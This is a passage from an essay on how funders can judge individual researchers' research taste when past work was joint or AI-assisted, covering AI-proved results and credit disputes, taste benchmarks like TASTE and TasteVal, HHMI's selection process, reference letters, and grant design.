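If so, people had little left to decide except which problem to attack and whether to publish. The byline doesn't show who chose the problem, or whether Claude did. OpenAI announced its own disproof on the same day, so that choice may not have been very unusual.

Some results that involve Claude do not appear under its name. Two academics signed the paper on 3SUM and APSP. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on a personal website as work done with Claude. A funder who compared only the bylines might think people played very different parts in the three results, when the difference could be mostly in how the results were presented.

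The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. It also asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, to look for the earlier work behind a model's ideas, and to say so when they can't trace it. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. But the mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks authorship should be open to AI, according to the newsletter Silicon Reckoner.

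Publishers may settle some of this. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* points out that the Association for Computing Machinery accepts only identifiable human beings as authors and does not allow collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name people to publish in its journals. A team of physicists had already found a compromise of sorts in February 2026, when they listed an OpenAI employee as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe in *What does generative AI mean for science?*

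Responsibility is a good reason to require human names, but people can take responsibility for an argument without having had any of the ideas in it, or even having read it. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes a submission to SODA, a leading conference on algorithms, whose authors admitted that a language model had generated all of it and that they had never read it. If every byline must be human, papers like this one have the same kind of byline as papers in which people made every important choice.

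The byline can also depend on who had access to the model. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) accepts a company as an author when the company uses its own unreleased model. Once the model is released, the blog treats it as a tool, and an outsider who uses it to solve an open problem with a single prompt only has to disclose the model's role. By that standard, if Vassilevska Williams had entered her two prompts before Anthropic's model found the proof, she and Akmal could have published much the same result under their own names.

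### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal model had resolved one of the most famous problems in mathematics by proving that a fluid which starts smoothly can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. Twelve hours earlier, Quanta Magazine reports, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had announced a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Both results rely on a smooth external force acting on the fluid. Buckmaster said that almost nobody else was pursuing this route and that OpenAI had started only after hearing of their progress. He also said that he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained the model on their sessions with Codex, its coding tool, but that he was not accusing anyone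 and did not know whether OpenAI had used their data. OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. It says it gave its agents every official version of the problem, including those with a force. It also wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. In a firmer statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, the company said it was impossible for Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system.

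Whichever account is right, other people may deserve much of the credit for the approach. Buckmaster traces the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing similar breakdowns with rougher forces. A funder who followed only the argument between Buckmaster and OpenAI could easily overlook them.

Baker (2026) warns in *AI Didn't Steal the Mathematician's Work, Sam Altman Did* that researchers who fear losing credit in this way will share their work only with a few trusted colleagues until it is finished. Baker does not claim to know whether the allegation is true. If researchers become more secretive, funders will also lose the talks and working papers that can show who had an idea first.

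OpenAI's account describes several decisions that a byline would not show. The researchers set the model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. When about 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem, the researchers judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising target now and moved agents to it from the other problems. They then used Codex to combine the most useful insights from different groups of agents. Seeing what the Euler result made possible was probably good strategic taste, but OpenAI attributes each decision only to "we".

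The scale of the effort also made good judgment less necessary. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth while others tried to prove that they don't, so nobody had to guess which was true. A mathematician with two years and one student would have had to guess, so a success would have revealed more about that person's taste.

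### What a useful disclosure would contain

For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read 152 papers that appeared in two areas of mathematics during one week of September 2026. About 56% had no statement about AI, 35% reported using it for the mathematics, and the rest reported either no use or use only for tasks such as editing. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine.

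Statements about AI use are often too vague to help. Kretschmer, who helped select papers for SODA, found that only a few of the well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to be useful. De Bie recommends naming the model, the theorem or section it worked on, and whether it was used to explore, prove or review. Those details would show much of what the model did, but a funder would also want to know who chose the problem, who suggested the approach, and how many outputs the authors looked through before choosing one.

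Saved prompts could be better evidence on some of these questions than anyone's memory of a conversation, because they record exactly what a person suggested and when. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts. But Buckmaster says the team had used Codex to write the prompt he saw, so a prompt may not be a person's own work. Vassilevska Williams says a model can also pass on other researchers' ideas without attribution, so people who use one may be wrong about which ideas are their own.

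Detailed records would be especially useful in alignment research, because no proof checker can confirm that an experiment on a chatbot means what the researchers think it means. Suppose that in the project on a misleading safety test, an AI agent runs the experiments and lists 30 unexpected results, and the student picks the one that exposes the problem. A random choice would have had a 1 in 30 chance of being that result, so the student's choice is fairly good evidence of taste. It would be much weaker evidence if the agent had put that result at the top of the list and explained why it mattered. Two sentences in the paper would be enough to record which of these happened.

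## Can a person's judgment be tested apart from their team's results?

A funder could test researchers' judgment without working out who did what on past projects. Each applicant, working alone, would choose between research proposals or predict how experiments turned out, and the funder would score the answers. The idea is plausible because individual tests predicted how well managers led their teams in the Essex experiment.

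Scoring is the hard part of testing judgment, because nobody can look up which of two research proposals is better. Test designers have scored answers against other experts' opinions, citations, or the experiment's actual results. They built most of these tests to measure AI models, but several also show how well people do.

### Agreeing with other researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test of judgment about AI safety research. The test shows two proposals, and the correct answer is the one an experienced researcher preferred.

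Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a fellowship programme. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have motivated the proposals. One was what research would help when a system does well on tests of its defences but new kinds of attack still get through. They discarded the poor questions, added some of their own and kept 45. The model drafted 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in total.

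Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them read each set of three proposals. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

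| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50%, so these researchers mostly did not agree about which proposals were better, and discussion did not help overall. A researcher's preference clearly matched other people's only when the researcher held it with strong confidence after discussion, which happened in less than a fifth of the comparisons. Even the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance, since those figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons.

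Baig and colleagues built the test from these confident preferences. They kept a pair only if the same researcher was confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often nobody in the other discussion pairs had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore randomly picked one outside researcher's score for each proposal and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs without ties. The figure rises to 83% when one outside researcher had scored both proposals, but that is based on only 50 pairs.

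The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the newest, Claude Opus 5, scored 51%. These results do not cover later models, such as Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not.

### What does 77% agreement mean?

The 77% figure measures how often one researcher's confident preference matched a preference derived from other people's scores. It is not any individual's score, because none of the researchers took the finished test.

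The filters removed comparisons on which researchers were unsure or saw little difference, so the test covers only the easy cases. It can't show who would choose well between two proposals that divide the experts. A funder may care most about those choices.

A bigger problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so nobody knows which would have led to good research. Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

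p² + (1 − p)².

If two people agree 77% of the time, each could be right 87% of the time. But they could also agree that often if each were right only 13% of the time. And if they tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they have read the same papers and admire the same people, their agreement is very little evidence of their accuracy.

Experts in another field have agreed with one another and been wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes 15 experts in getting website visitors to buy or sign up. They looked at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predicted which had done better with real visitors. Over 50 trials they were right 48.5% of the time, and their most confident answers were no more accurate. Yet their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.53. If their answers were evenly split between the two options, any two of them agreed about three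 times in four, much like the safety researchers. Their answers overlapped so much that, statistically, the 15 experts provided less information than two independent opinions would have.

Safety researchers may well understand their field better than these experts understood web pages, but a test that uses their opinions as the answer key can't show that they do. It would also penalise an applicant with better taste than the people who wrote the key. In TASTE, one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so an applicant who shared that person's preferences would have a considerable advantage.

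### Citations as the answer key

*TastyBench* used citations instead of expert opinion, ranking 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models with reinforcement learning by how quickly they were cited over their first 15 months. AI models read a short description of each paper's idea, without the results, and chose between the papers two at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were all bad at this.

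Gemini did better when it could read the papers' introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results. Its ranking then correlated with the real one at 0.525. Because the ranking covered at most 38 papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.72.

The designers acknowledge that papers in their answer key may have gathered citations because their authors were famous or had a lot of computing power. If so, the team's influence still affects the answers, even though the person takes the test alone. The designers also selected only papers with at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether anyone can recognise a project that will fail.

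They had no human scores for the test either. A reader suggested that they first find out whether human researchers could do well on it, and they agreed that not knowing this was a key weakness. If researchers with excellent records did no better than anyone else, a funder would have no reason to use the test.

### Predicting results

Completed experiments provide a more reliable standard for scoring judgment, because their results are already known. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training. The task was to pick the method that had done better on most of the source paper's benchmarks.

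Twenty-five researchers who study language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each judgment. Majority votes within the groups of five were right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

Wen and colleagues also picked out the best researcher on each topic after seeing the scores, and these five were right 60% of the time. Each topic had about nine pairs, and if five people flipped coins for nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. So the 60% is no evidence that anyone in the group could predict results.

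The group's agreement is just as easy to misread, because each person's vote helps determine the majority. Individuals sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but people flipping coins would do so 69% of the time.

The results were at least partly predictable. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a full set of 1,585. Wen and colleagues also found that people often favored the worse idea when it was more mathematically complex. An applicant who could avoid this mistake would have a useful skill that many experts seem to lack.

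But an applicant could also do well because their employer has let them see unpublished results. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites evidence that language models make better predictions when they have records of past experiments. The same is probably true of people, and someone at a large AI lab may have seen hundreds of unpublished results. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predictions in biology, chemistry and physics, had human experts answer each question twice, the second time after reading background material. A funder could do the same and give more weight to the second set of answers, which would reduce an insider's advantage but not remove it.

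Predicting results is also different from choosing experiments. If everyone can predict a result, the experiment is usually not worth running. Most of the researchers Evans's team surveyed would not have predicted emergent misalignment, which is partly why the discovery was valuable. Someone with excellent taste may often pick experiments whose results they can't predict either.

### How many questions would a fair test need?

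Luck would affect the scores even if the answer key were perfect. When someone gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

On 92 pairs, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the person's true accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 86%. Someone who scored 65% could have a true accuracy of 55% to 75%. The difference between the two scores is not quite statistically significant.

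With only two applicants, a funder could accept this, because a person with a true accuracy of 65% would outscore one with 77% only about 3% of the time. But luck matters much more in a large pool. Among 40 people with a true accuracy of 65%, the luckiest would score about 76% on average. One person with a true accuracy of 77% who applied alongside them would come first only a little more than half the time.

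The real margin is wider, because the 92 pairs in TASTE are not independent. They reuse 50 proposals, four of which appear ten times each, so an applicant who misjudged one of those four could get ten of the 92 pairs wrong. If the 92 pairs carry as much information as 50 independent ones, the margin is about 12 percentage points. When Baig and colleagues removed every pair containing any of those four proposals, 52 pairs remained and human agreement fell to about 70%.

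A longer test would help. A funder would need to ask two people roughly 220 independent questions each to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between them if their true accuracies were 77% and 65%. If their accuracies were 77% and 72%, it would take roughly 1,200 questions each.

There are plenty of questions with known answers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) draws 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards, which record how well competing methods performed. The applicants' time is scarcer. At nine minutes per question, 220 questions would take 33 hours, and 1,200 would take 180 hours.

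Researchers could build a similar record more easily by writing down a prediction before each experiment they already planned to run. At one prediction per working day, each would have over 200 in a year. The records would be hard to compare between labs, though, because some labs run experiments with much more predictable results.

### Judging ideas and having them

The main objection to all these tests is that choosing between two proposals is much easier than thinking of a good one. In the project on a misleading safety test, the student noticed a pattern that nobody had pointed out. Someone who was given a description of the pattern and asked whether it deserved a closer look would not have had to notice it, which was most of the student's work. Some people are excellent critics but rarely have ideas of their own, and none of these tests would distinguish them from people who are good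 at both.

In other tests, people come up with ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise ways of reducing faults such as deception in a language model, and scored the methods on safety benchmarks. The best methods from AI agents scored higher. This tests whether people can solve a problem, but Chen and colleagues had already chosen the problem.

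Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, come closest to testing tactical taste with the team held constant. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight AI research problems. The experts decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Everyone had the same assistant and resources, and the score depended on how well the final solution worked, not on anyone's opinion or fame.

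Jaffe and Sherburn measured AI models against only the best human attempt at each problem. Those attempts took 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A funder could use the same design to compare people, but each attempt can last up to 120 hours. Few applicants would have time for more than one or two, which is too few to average out luck.

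Choosing the problem is the hardest part to test. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tries to test it by giving AI models the literature up to 2025 and comparing their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. A reader of *TastyBench* had suggested a similar test for people as well as models. But this standard rewards people for proposing what the field was about to do anyway. Someone who saw a neglected problem that nobody else took up until 2030 would score poorly, although a funder that backs people rather than projects might most want to find that applicant.

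Experts may not agree on what a good question is. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had doctoral students compare AI models' research proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder. The students usually thought the newest models had better study designs but less valuable questions. Yet they did not consistently agree with one another about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in such a varied field. Or it may be real but hard for doctoral students to see in a short summary.

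A funder using these tests can be sure that the applicant's colleagues did not produce the answers, which no publication record can show. A test could also identify a good judge whose name has only ever appeared in the middle of author lists. But people also learn from colleagues what good research looks like. Baig and colleagues recruited their ten researchers through MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Applicants from the same circles have probably learned to like the same kinds of proposals, and would do better on TASTE than an outsider with equally good judgment.

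## How can a funder choose people when their past work was joint?

Funders chose people long before anyone tried to test research taste. The best-known example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which employs biomedical researchers for seven-year terms while they keep their laboratories at American universities. HHMI pays their salaries and research costs and can renew their appointments indefinitely. Applicants must have started their first independent faculty job at least seven years earlier.

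### How HHMI chooses investigators

HHMI planned to appoint about 25 people in its 2024 round, according to Caltech's *2024 HHMI Investigator Competition*. *Grants 360°*, Johns Hopkins University's advice to its own applicants, estimates that 2% to 3% of applicants succeed. Scientists read the applications and choose fewer than 10% of applicants as semifinalists. Each semifinalist records a 15-minute talk, then gives a three-minute presentation to a panel and answers questions for seven to ten minutes.

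That leaves little time to ask who did what, so the panel relies heavily on the written application. A major part of the application is five articles from the past five to seven years that the applicant selects as most significant. HHMI considers five such articles again when it decides whether to renew an appointment, according to DORA's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI)*.

Limiting the list to five publications reduces the reward for getting one's name on as many papers as possible, but it doesn't show who made the decisions behind them. In announcing its 2013 competition, HHMI said it wanted people who "identify and pursue significant biological questions", which is close to strategic taste. It asked applicants for a paragraph on the significance of each publication, but not on their part in it. Johns Hopkins advises its applicants to focus these summaries on their own role. The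 panel then learns about that role mainly from the applicant, and coauthors tend to overstate their share of the work even when they have nothing to gain.

Applicants also face what HHMI calls the deletion test. At UC Davis' *HHMI Application Strategy Workshop* (2026), where HHMI scientists advised their colleagues, the organiser said the test is whether someone else would answer the same questions on a similar timeline if the applicant did not exist. This form of counterfactual contribution is useful for judging taste because it concerns which questions get answered. But applicants make the case themselves. Siobhan Brady, a plant biologist who became an HHMI investigator in 2024, tested her explanation on other researchers and revised the parts that didn't convince them. That probably made a good case clearer, but the same process could make a weak case more persuasive.

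HHMI can tolerate some uncertainty about credit because in practice it backs a laboratory. If the students supply half the good ideas, HHMI's money still supports those ideas. Under the 2013 terms, new investigators would lose the appointment if they moved to another institution during their first term. HHMI's publication policy, *Immediate Access to Research*, in force since January 2026, also treats the lab as a unit. It counts a paper as a major contribution from a lab if the HHMI scientist or any lab member is a first, last or corresponding author.

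The seven years of independence also help, because many of a lab's students will have left and been replaced in that time. If the lab has chosen good questions throughout, its head is more likely to be the reason than any one student, although a famous lab also attracts good students. A funder has no such record for someone who has just left a large team.

For newer faculty, HHMI gets more information from other people. In 2023, HHMI's *Freeman Hrabowski Scholars Program* required two letters from mentors who knew the applicant's research. In the 2025 round, HHMI also surveyed finalists' current lab members and former trainees about the finalist's mentoring and leadership, according to Grantable's *Freeman Hrabowski Scholars Program*. Many of these people would know who first suggested an important experiment, so HHMI could learn a lot by asking them.

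Reputation and presentation still affect the outcome. Applicants have to leave out journal names, but reviewers can still be influenced by whom they work with. Neil Hunter, who has reviewed for the early-career programme three times, said at the UC Davis workshop that panels are impressed when junior researchers already collaborate with leading people in their field. Such collaborations may show that good judges rate the applicant highly, but they also make it harder to tell whose ideas are in the papers. Theanne Griffith, who won a place on a later attempt, said that the failed and successful applications contained largely similar ideas, but the successful one was better organised.

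### What alignment funders ask

Funders of alignment research often back people with much shorter records, and they ask for less. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Its *Career development and transition funding* requires individual applicants to submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a two-page CV, an academic transcript and answers to a few other questions. Staff sometimes also interview applicants briefly by video.

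Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical AI safety research. Applicants began by submitting a 300-word expression of interest. For small grants, staff expected to decide from a fuller plan and a short video call. They promised to discuss their main doubts further before making larger grants.

Of these programmes, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, comes closest to asking about research taste. Its criteria include "strategic judgment", meaning the ability to make well-thought-out decisions under uncertainty or time pressure. Staff first assess this and the applicant's track record from a form that should take no more than an hour to complete, then look more closely at applicants who reach the next stage.

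None of these three calls explains how staff divide the credit for joint work, though the forms or interviewers may ask about it. In one of Coefficient Giving's own success stories, Alexandra Souly, a former Microsoft engineer, used a grant to study machine learning, then coauthored a widely used test of attempts to get past chatbots' safety training and joined the UK's AI Security Institute. The grant looks successful, but all the papers in the account are joint, so another funder could not tell from it which decisions in them were Souly's.

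*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* describes the fund as one of the first to make small grants to individuals. In the process the fund has described, one manager scores an application from −5 to +5, other managers may add scores, and the average determines whether the application is funded. Averaging reduces the influence of one manager's quirks, but it helps much less if all the managers have heard the same story about who was responsible for the applicant's best-known paper.

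Some reviewers ask directly about a candidate's role. Whitlock (2024), in *Notes on selection criteria from an HFSP review committee panelist*, lists questions that come up at the Human Frontier Science Program, which funds life sciences research, such as whether candidates set up a new technology or method in their doctoral lab. A former supervisor can confirm the answer, which distinguishes the student's contribution from the lab's better than a publication list does. It is weaker evidence of taste, because the supervisor may have told the student which method to set up.

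### How much is a reference worth?

Suppose a lab chose an excellent research direction, and any of five people could have been responsible. A funder with no other information gives each of them a 20% chance. It then asks a referee, who names the right person 60% of the time and each of the four wrong people 10% of the time. If the referee names A, the chance that A set the direction is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%.

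A second letter can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on where its author got the information.

| Letters the funder receives | Chance that A set the direction |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One names A | 60% |
| Two independent letters name A | 90% |
| Two letters name A, but the second repeats the first | 60% |
| One names A and an independent one names B | 40% |

In practice, a funder rarely knows whether two letters are independent. If there is a 50% chance that the second referee is repeating the first, two letters naming A raise the chance to only 69%. Colleagues who have discussed a project for years may repeat one another without realising it, so a third or fourth letter from the same group may add very little.

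It also matters who picks the referee. Suppose A has four colleagues as reliable as the referee above, knows what each would say, and asks for a letter from one who will name A. If A set the direction, at least one of the four will name A about 97% of the time. If A did not, at least one will still name A 34% of the time. The letter therefore raises the chance that A set the direction to only 41%, compared with 60% if the funder had picked the colleague at random.

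Fame distorts letters in a different way. Suppose A is the famous head of the lab, and when referees misattribute a junior colleague's idea, they usually credit A. When a junior colleague set the direction, a referee names that person 60% of the time, A 30%, and one of the other three juniors 10%. When A set the direction, the referee is as reliable as before. A letter naming A then raises the chance that A set the direction only from 20% to 33%, while a letter naming a junior colleague raises that person's chance to 75%. A funder should therefore pay particular attention when a referee credits someone unexpected.

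### Why is this person available?

The people who know most about a researcher's judgment often work at the lab the researcher is leaving. In 1984, the economist Michael Waldman considered a similar imbalance, in which employers know how able their workers are but rival firms see only what jobs those workers hold. Rivals take a promotion as a sign that someone is good and make offers, so the employer has a reason to promote fewer people than it otherwise would. In 1986, the economist Bruce Greenwald argued that employers try hardest to keep their best workers, so the people who change jobs tend to be weaker than those who stay.

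Both arguments could apply to AI labs. A lab that publicly names the person who chose a successful direction makes that person easier to hire away, so it may prefer to credit the team. It can also offer its best researchers more money, staff or computing power when they think of leaving.

Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers have excellent taste, and 30 people consider leaving, including six of those 20. The lab persuades four of the six to stay, but only four of the other 24. Of the 22 who leave, two (9%) have excellent taste. A funder who assumed that the leavers were typical of the lab would expect 20%.

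The main reply is that some people leave over values or strategy, and more money will not keep them. For example, after leaving OpenAI, Jan Leike publicly complained about computing power for safety work. If ten more people leave the imaginary lab over a safety dispute that has nothing to do with ability, the 20% estimate is right for this group, and about two of them will have excellent taste.

A funder can't simply believe every researcher who claims to have left a lab on principle, since someone the lab was happy to lose could say the same. The claim is more convincing if the researcher objected in writing months before leaving, or turned down a serious offer to stay. Such an offer suggests that the lab valued the researcher enough to pay to keep them, though a confidentiality agreement may prevent the researcher from showing it.

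A lab's opinion of a researcher may also be a poor guide for a funder with different goals. The lab may let someone go because their best ideas concern problems it would rather not study, or try hard to keep someone whose judgment is mostly useful for building products. I think the pattern Greenwald described is a good reason to ask why someone is leaving, but not to reject them. It also barely applies to students and independent researchers, who have no lab trying to keep them.

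### What a funder can do about it

A funder unsure who deserves the credit can look for better evidence or change the grant so that mistakes do less damage.

| Response | Main cost | Error it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for dated records of decisions and rejected options | Applicants' time, and access to confidential documents | Believing a story that someone improved afterwards |
| Interview several colleagues separately | Grantmakers' time | Crediting the wrong member of the team |
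| Fund a pair or a whole team | More money per grant | Separating people who need each other |
| Stage the grant | Short deadlines and repeated reviews | Spending years on a poor choice |
| Fund a project instead | Less freedom to change direction | Relying on credit for past work |

Dated records are the best evidence of choices that never led to a paper. Publications mostly show successes, although Brady said that an applicant's academic record shows which risky decisions they made and which of them succeeded. A planning document from two years ago might list five options and the reasons for rejecting four, so the funder could judge the reasoning as it stood before anyone knew the result.

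Applicants can still choose which documents to send, and a person with 50 written predictions can probably find three that look brilliant. A funder would do better to ask for every proposal from a particular period, such as the last six months of a project. Even then, this method favours people who write things down, and employees of AI labs may not be allowed to share anything. A funder can avoid some of these problems by asking its own grantees to keep a short log that it can read when they apply for renewal.

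Interviews with the applicant's colleagues can show who persuaded the others, which documents may not record. The funder should choose which colleagues to interview, speak to them separately, and ask about one decision rather than overall credit. If possible, at least one of them should no longer depend on the applicant for references or money.

Grantmakers' time is a serious constraint. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate and recommend AI safety grants. While working at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good proposals rejected or delayed because too few staff were available to evaluate them. If each interview takes two hours including preparation and notes, three interviews with colleagues for each of 200 applicants would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. Doing this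 for only the 20 finalists would take three weeks.

Funding a pair makes most sense when the evidence points to two people. In the referee example, if one letter names A and another names B, each has a 40% chance of being the right person. Funding both raises the chance of including that person to 80%, at twice the price. It also preserves whatever the two can do only together, which matters because people often perform worse after leaving their teammates. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call allowed for this by offering to pay the salaries of applicants' collaborators on a project.

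The disadvantage is that the funder may support someone who adds little. It will also learn nothing about which of the two has better judgment, so it will face the same problem if they later apply separately.

A funder can limit how much it loses on a wrong choice by funding people in stages. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving said it usually prefers to start with one or two years of funding and consider renewal once it has more evidence. Hazell says grantmakers can also make the second half of a grant depend on milestones. One of Hazell's examples of a small early bet is the training programme MATS, which got its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and its cohorts now have around 100. Hazell chose this example because it turned out well, so it doesn't show how often such bets succeed.

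Suppose a funder gives short grants to 20 researchers, five of whom have excellent taste. When the grants end, the funder reviews them and renews funding for four of those five and for five of the other 15. The share of funded researchers with excellent taste rises from 25% to 44%, but the funder loses one of the five it wanted to find.

A real review may be much less accurate, because one year is rarely enough to show whether a research question was good. Researchers who need results quickly will also tend to choose safe questions. Hunter said that HHMI's flexible money let the lab follow up a small observation, which grew into one of its main projects.

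Judging grantees by milestones can also penalise good decisions. Coefficient Giving gave Bryce Cai a grant to move into technical AI safety, and Cai planned introductory projects on subjects such as interpretability. Cai then took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed a test of how well AI agents use biology software, and got a full-time job there. If the money had depended on finishing the original projects, Cai might have turned the internship down. Reviewers could allow for such changes by asking grantees what they chose, what they rejected and why.

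A project grant avoids some of these problems because reviewers can judge the plan itself without knowing who deserved the credit for a paper three years ago. They still can't be sure that the applicant thought of the plan, since a supervisor or an AI model may have suggested it. Project grants also tend to favour predictable work. Hunter said that many people who apply to the National Institutes of Health already know the expected outcome and may have half the data. A funder that relies on project grants may credit the wrong person less often, but it will also support fewer questions that only one person thinks are worth asking.

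### Does the funder need to get the credit exactly right?

When grants are small and renewable, there is a good argument for accepting rough answers. Even perfect attribution would leave a lot of uncertainty about taste: in the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, one successful choice raised the chance of excellent taste only from 10% to 36%. If the funder is only 60% sure that A made the choice, the figure for A is

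0.6 × 36% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 25%.

A second independent letter raises the 60% to 90%, which brings the figure to 33%. Complete certainty would add only three more percentage points, so the first few hours of checking are much more useful than the last few. For a six-month grant, the funder may learn more by paying A to make another choice than by continuing to investigate the old one.

The opposing argument is that small mistakes grow as other people rely on them. Suppose one letter persuades a funder to support A. A second funder treats that grant as independent evidence that A set the direction, and a third treats both grants the same way. If each grant counts as much as a letter, the third funder will start 90% sure that A set the direction and will be 98% sure after getting one letter of its own. If that letter repeats the first letter's account, the correct figure is still 60%.

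The money can also help A's next project succeed even if A has ordinary taste, and a renewal based on that success would repeat the original mistake. Meanwhile, the person who actually chose the direction may have left research. Renewals let a funder reassess only the people it chose.

I think the second argument is more a reason to be careful about how funders use earlier grants than a reason to investigate every small one. A funder could make a six-month grant after one or two conversations and record how sure it was, who told it what, and which colleagues might deserve the credit instead. If A later applies for five years of funding, the next reviewers could look for evidence that did not come from the same people. They could also contact the other four people who may have made the original decision, at least one of whom may never have thought of applying.
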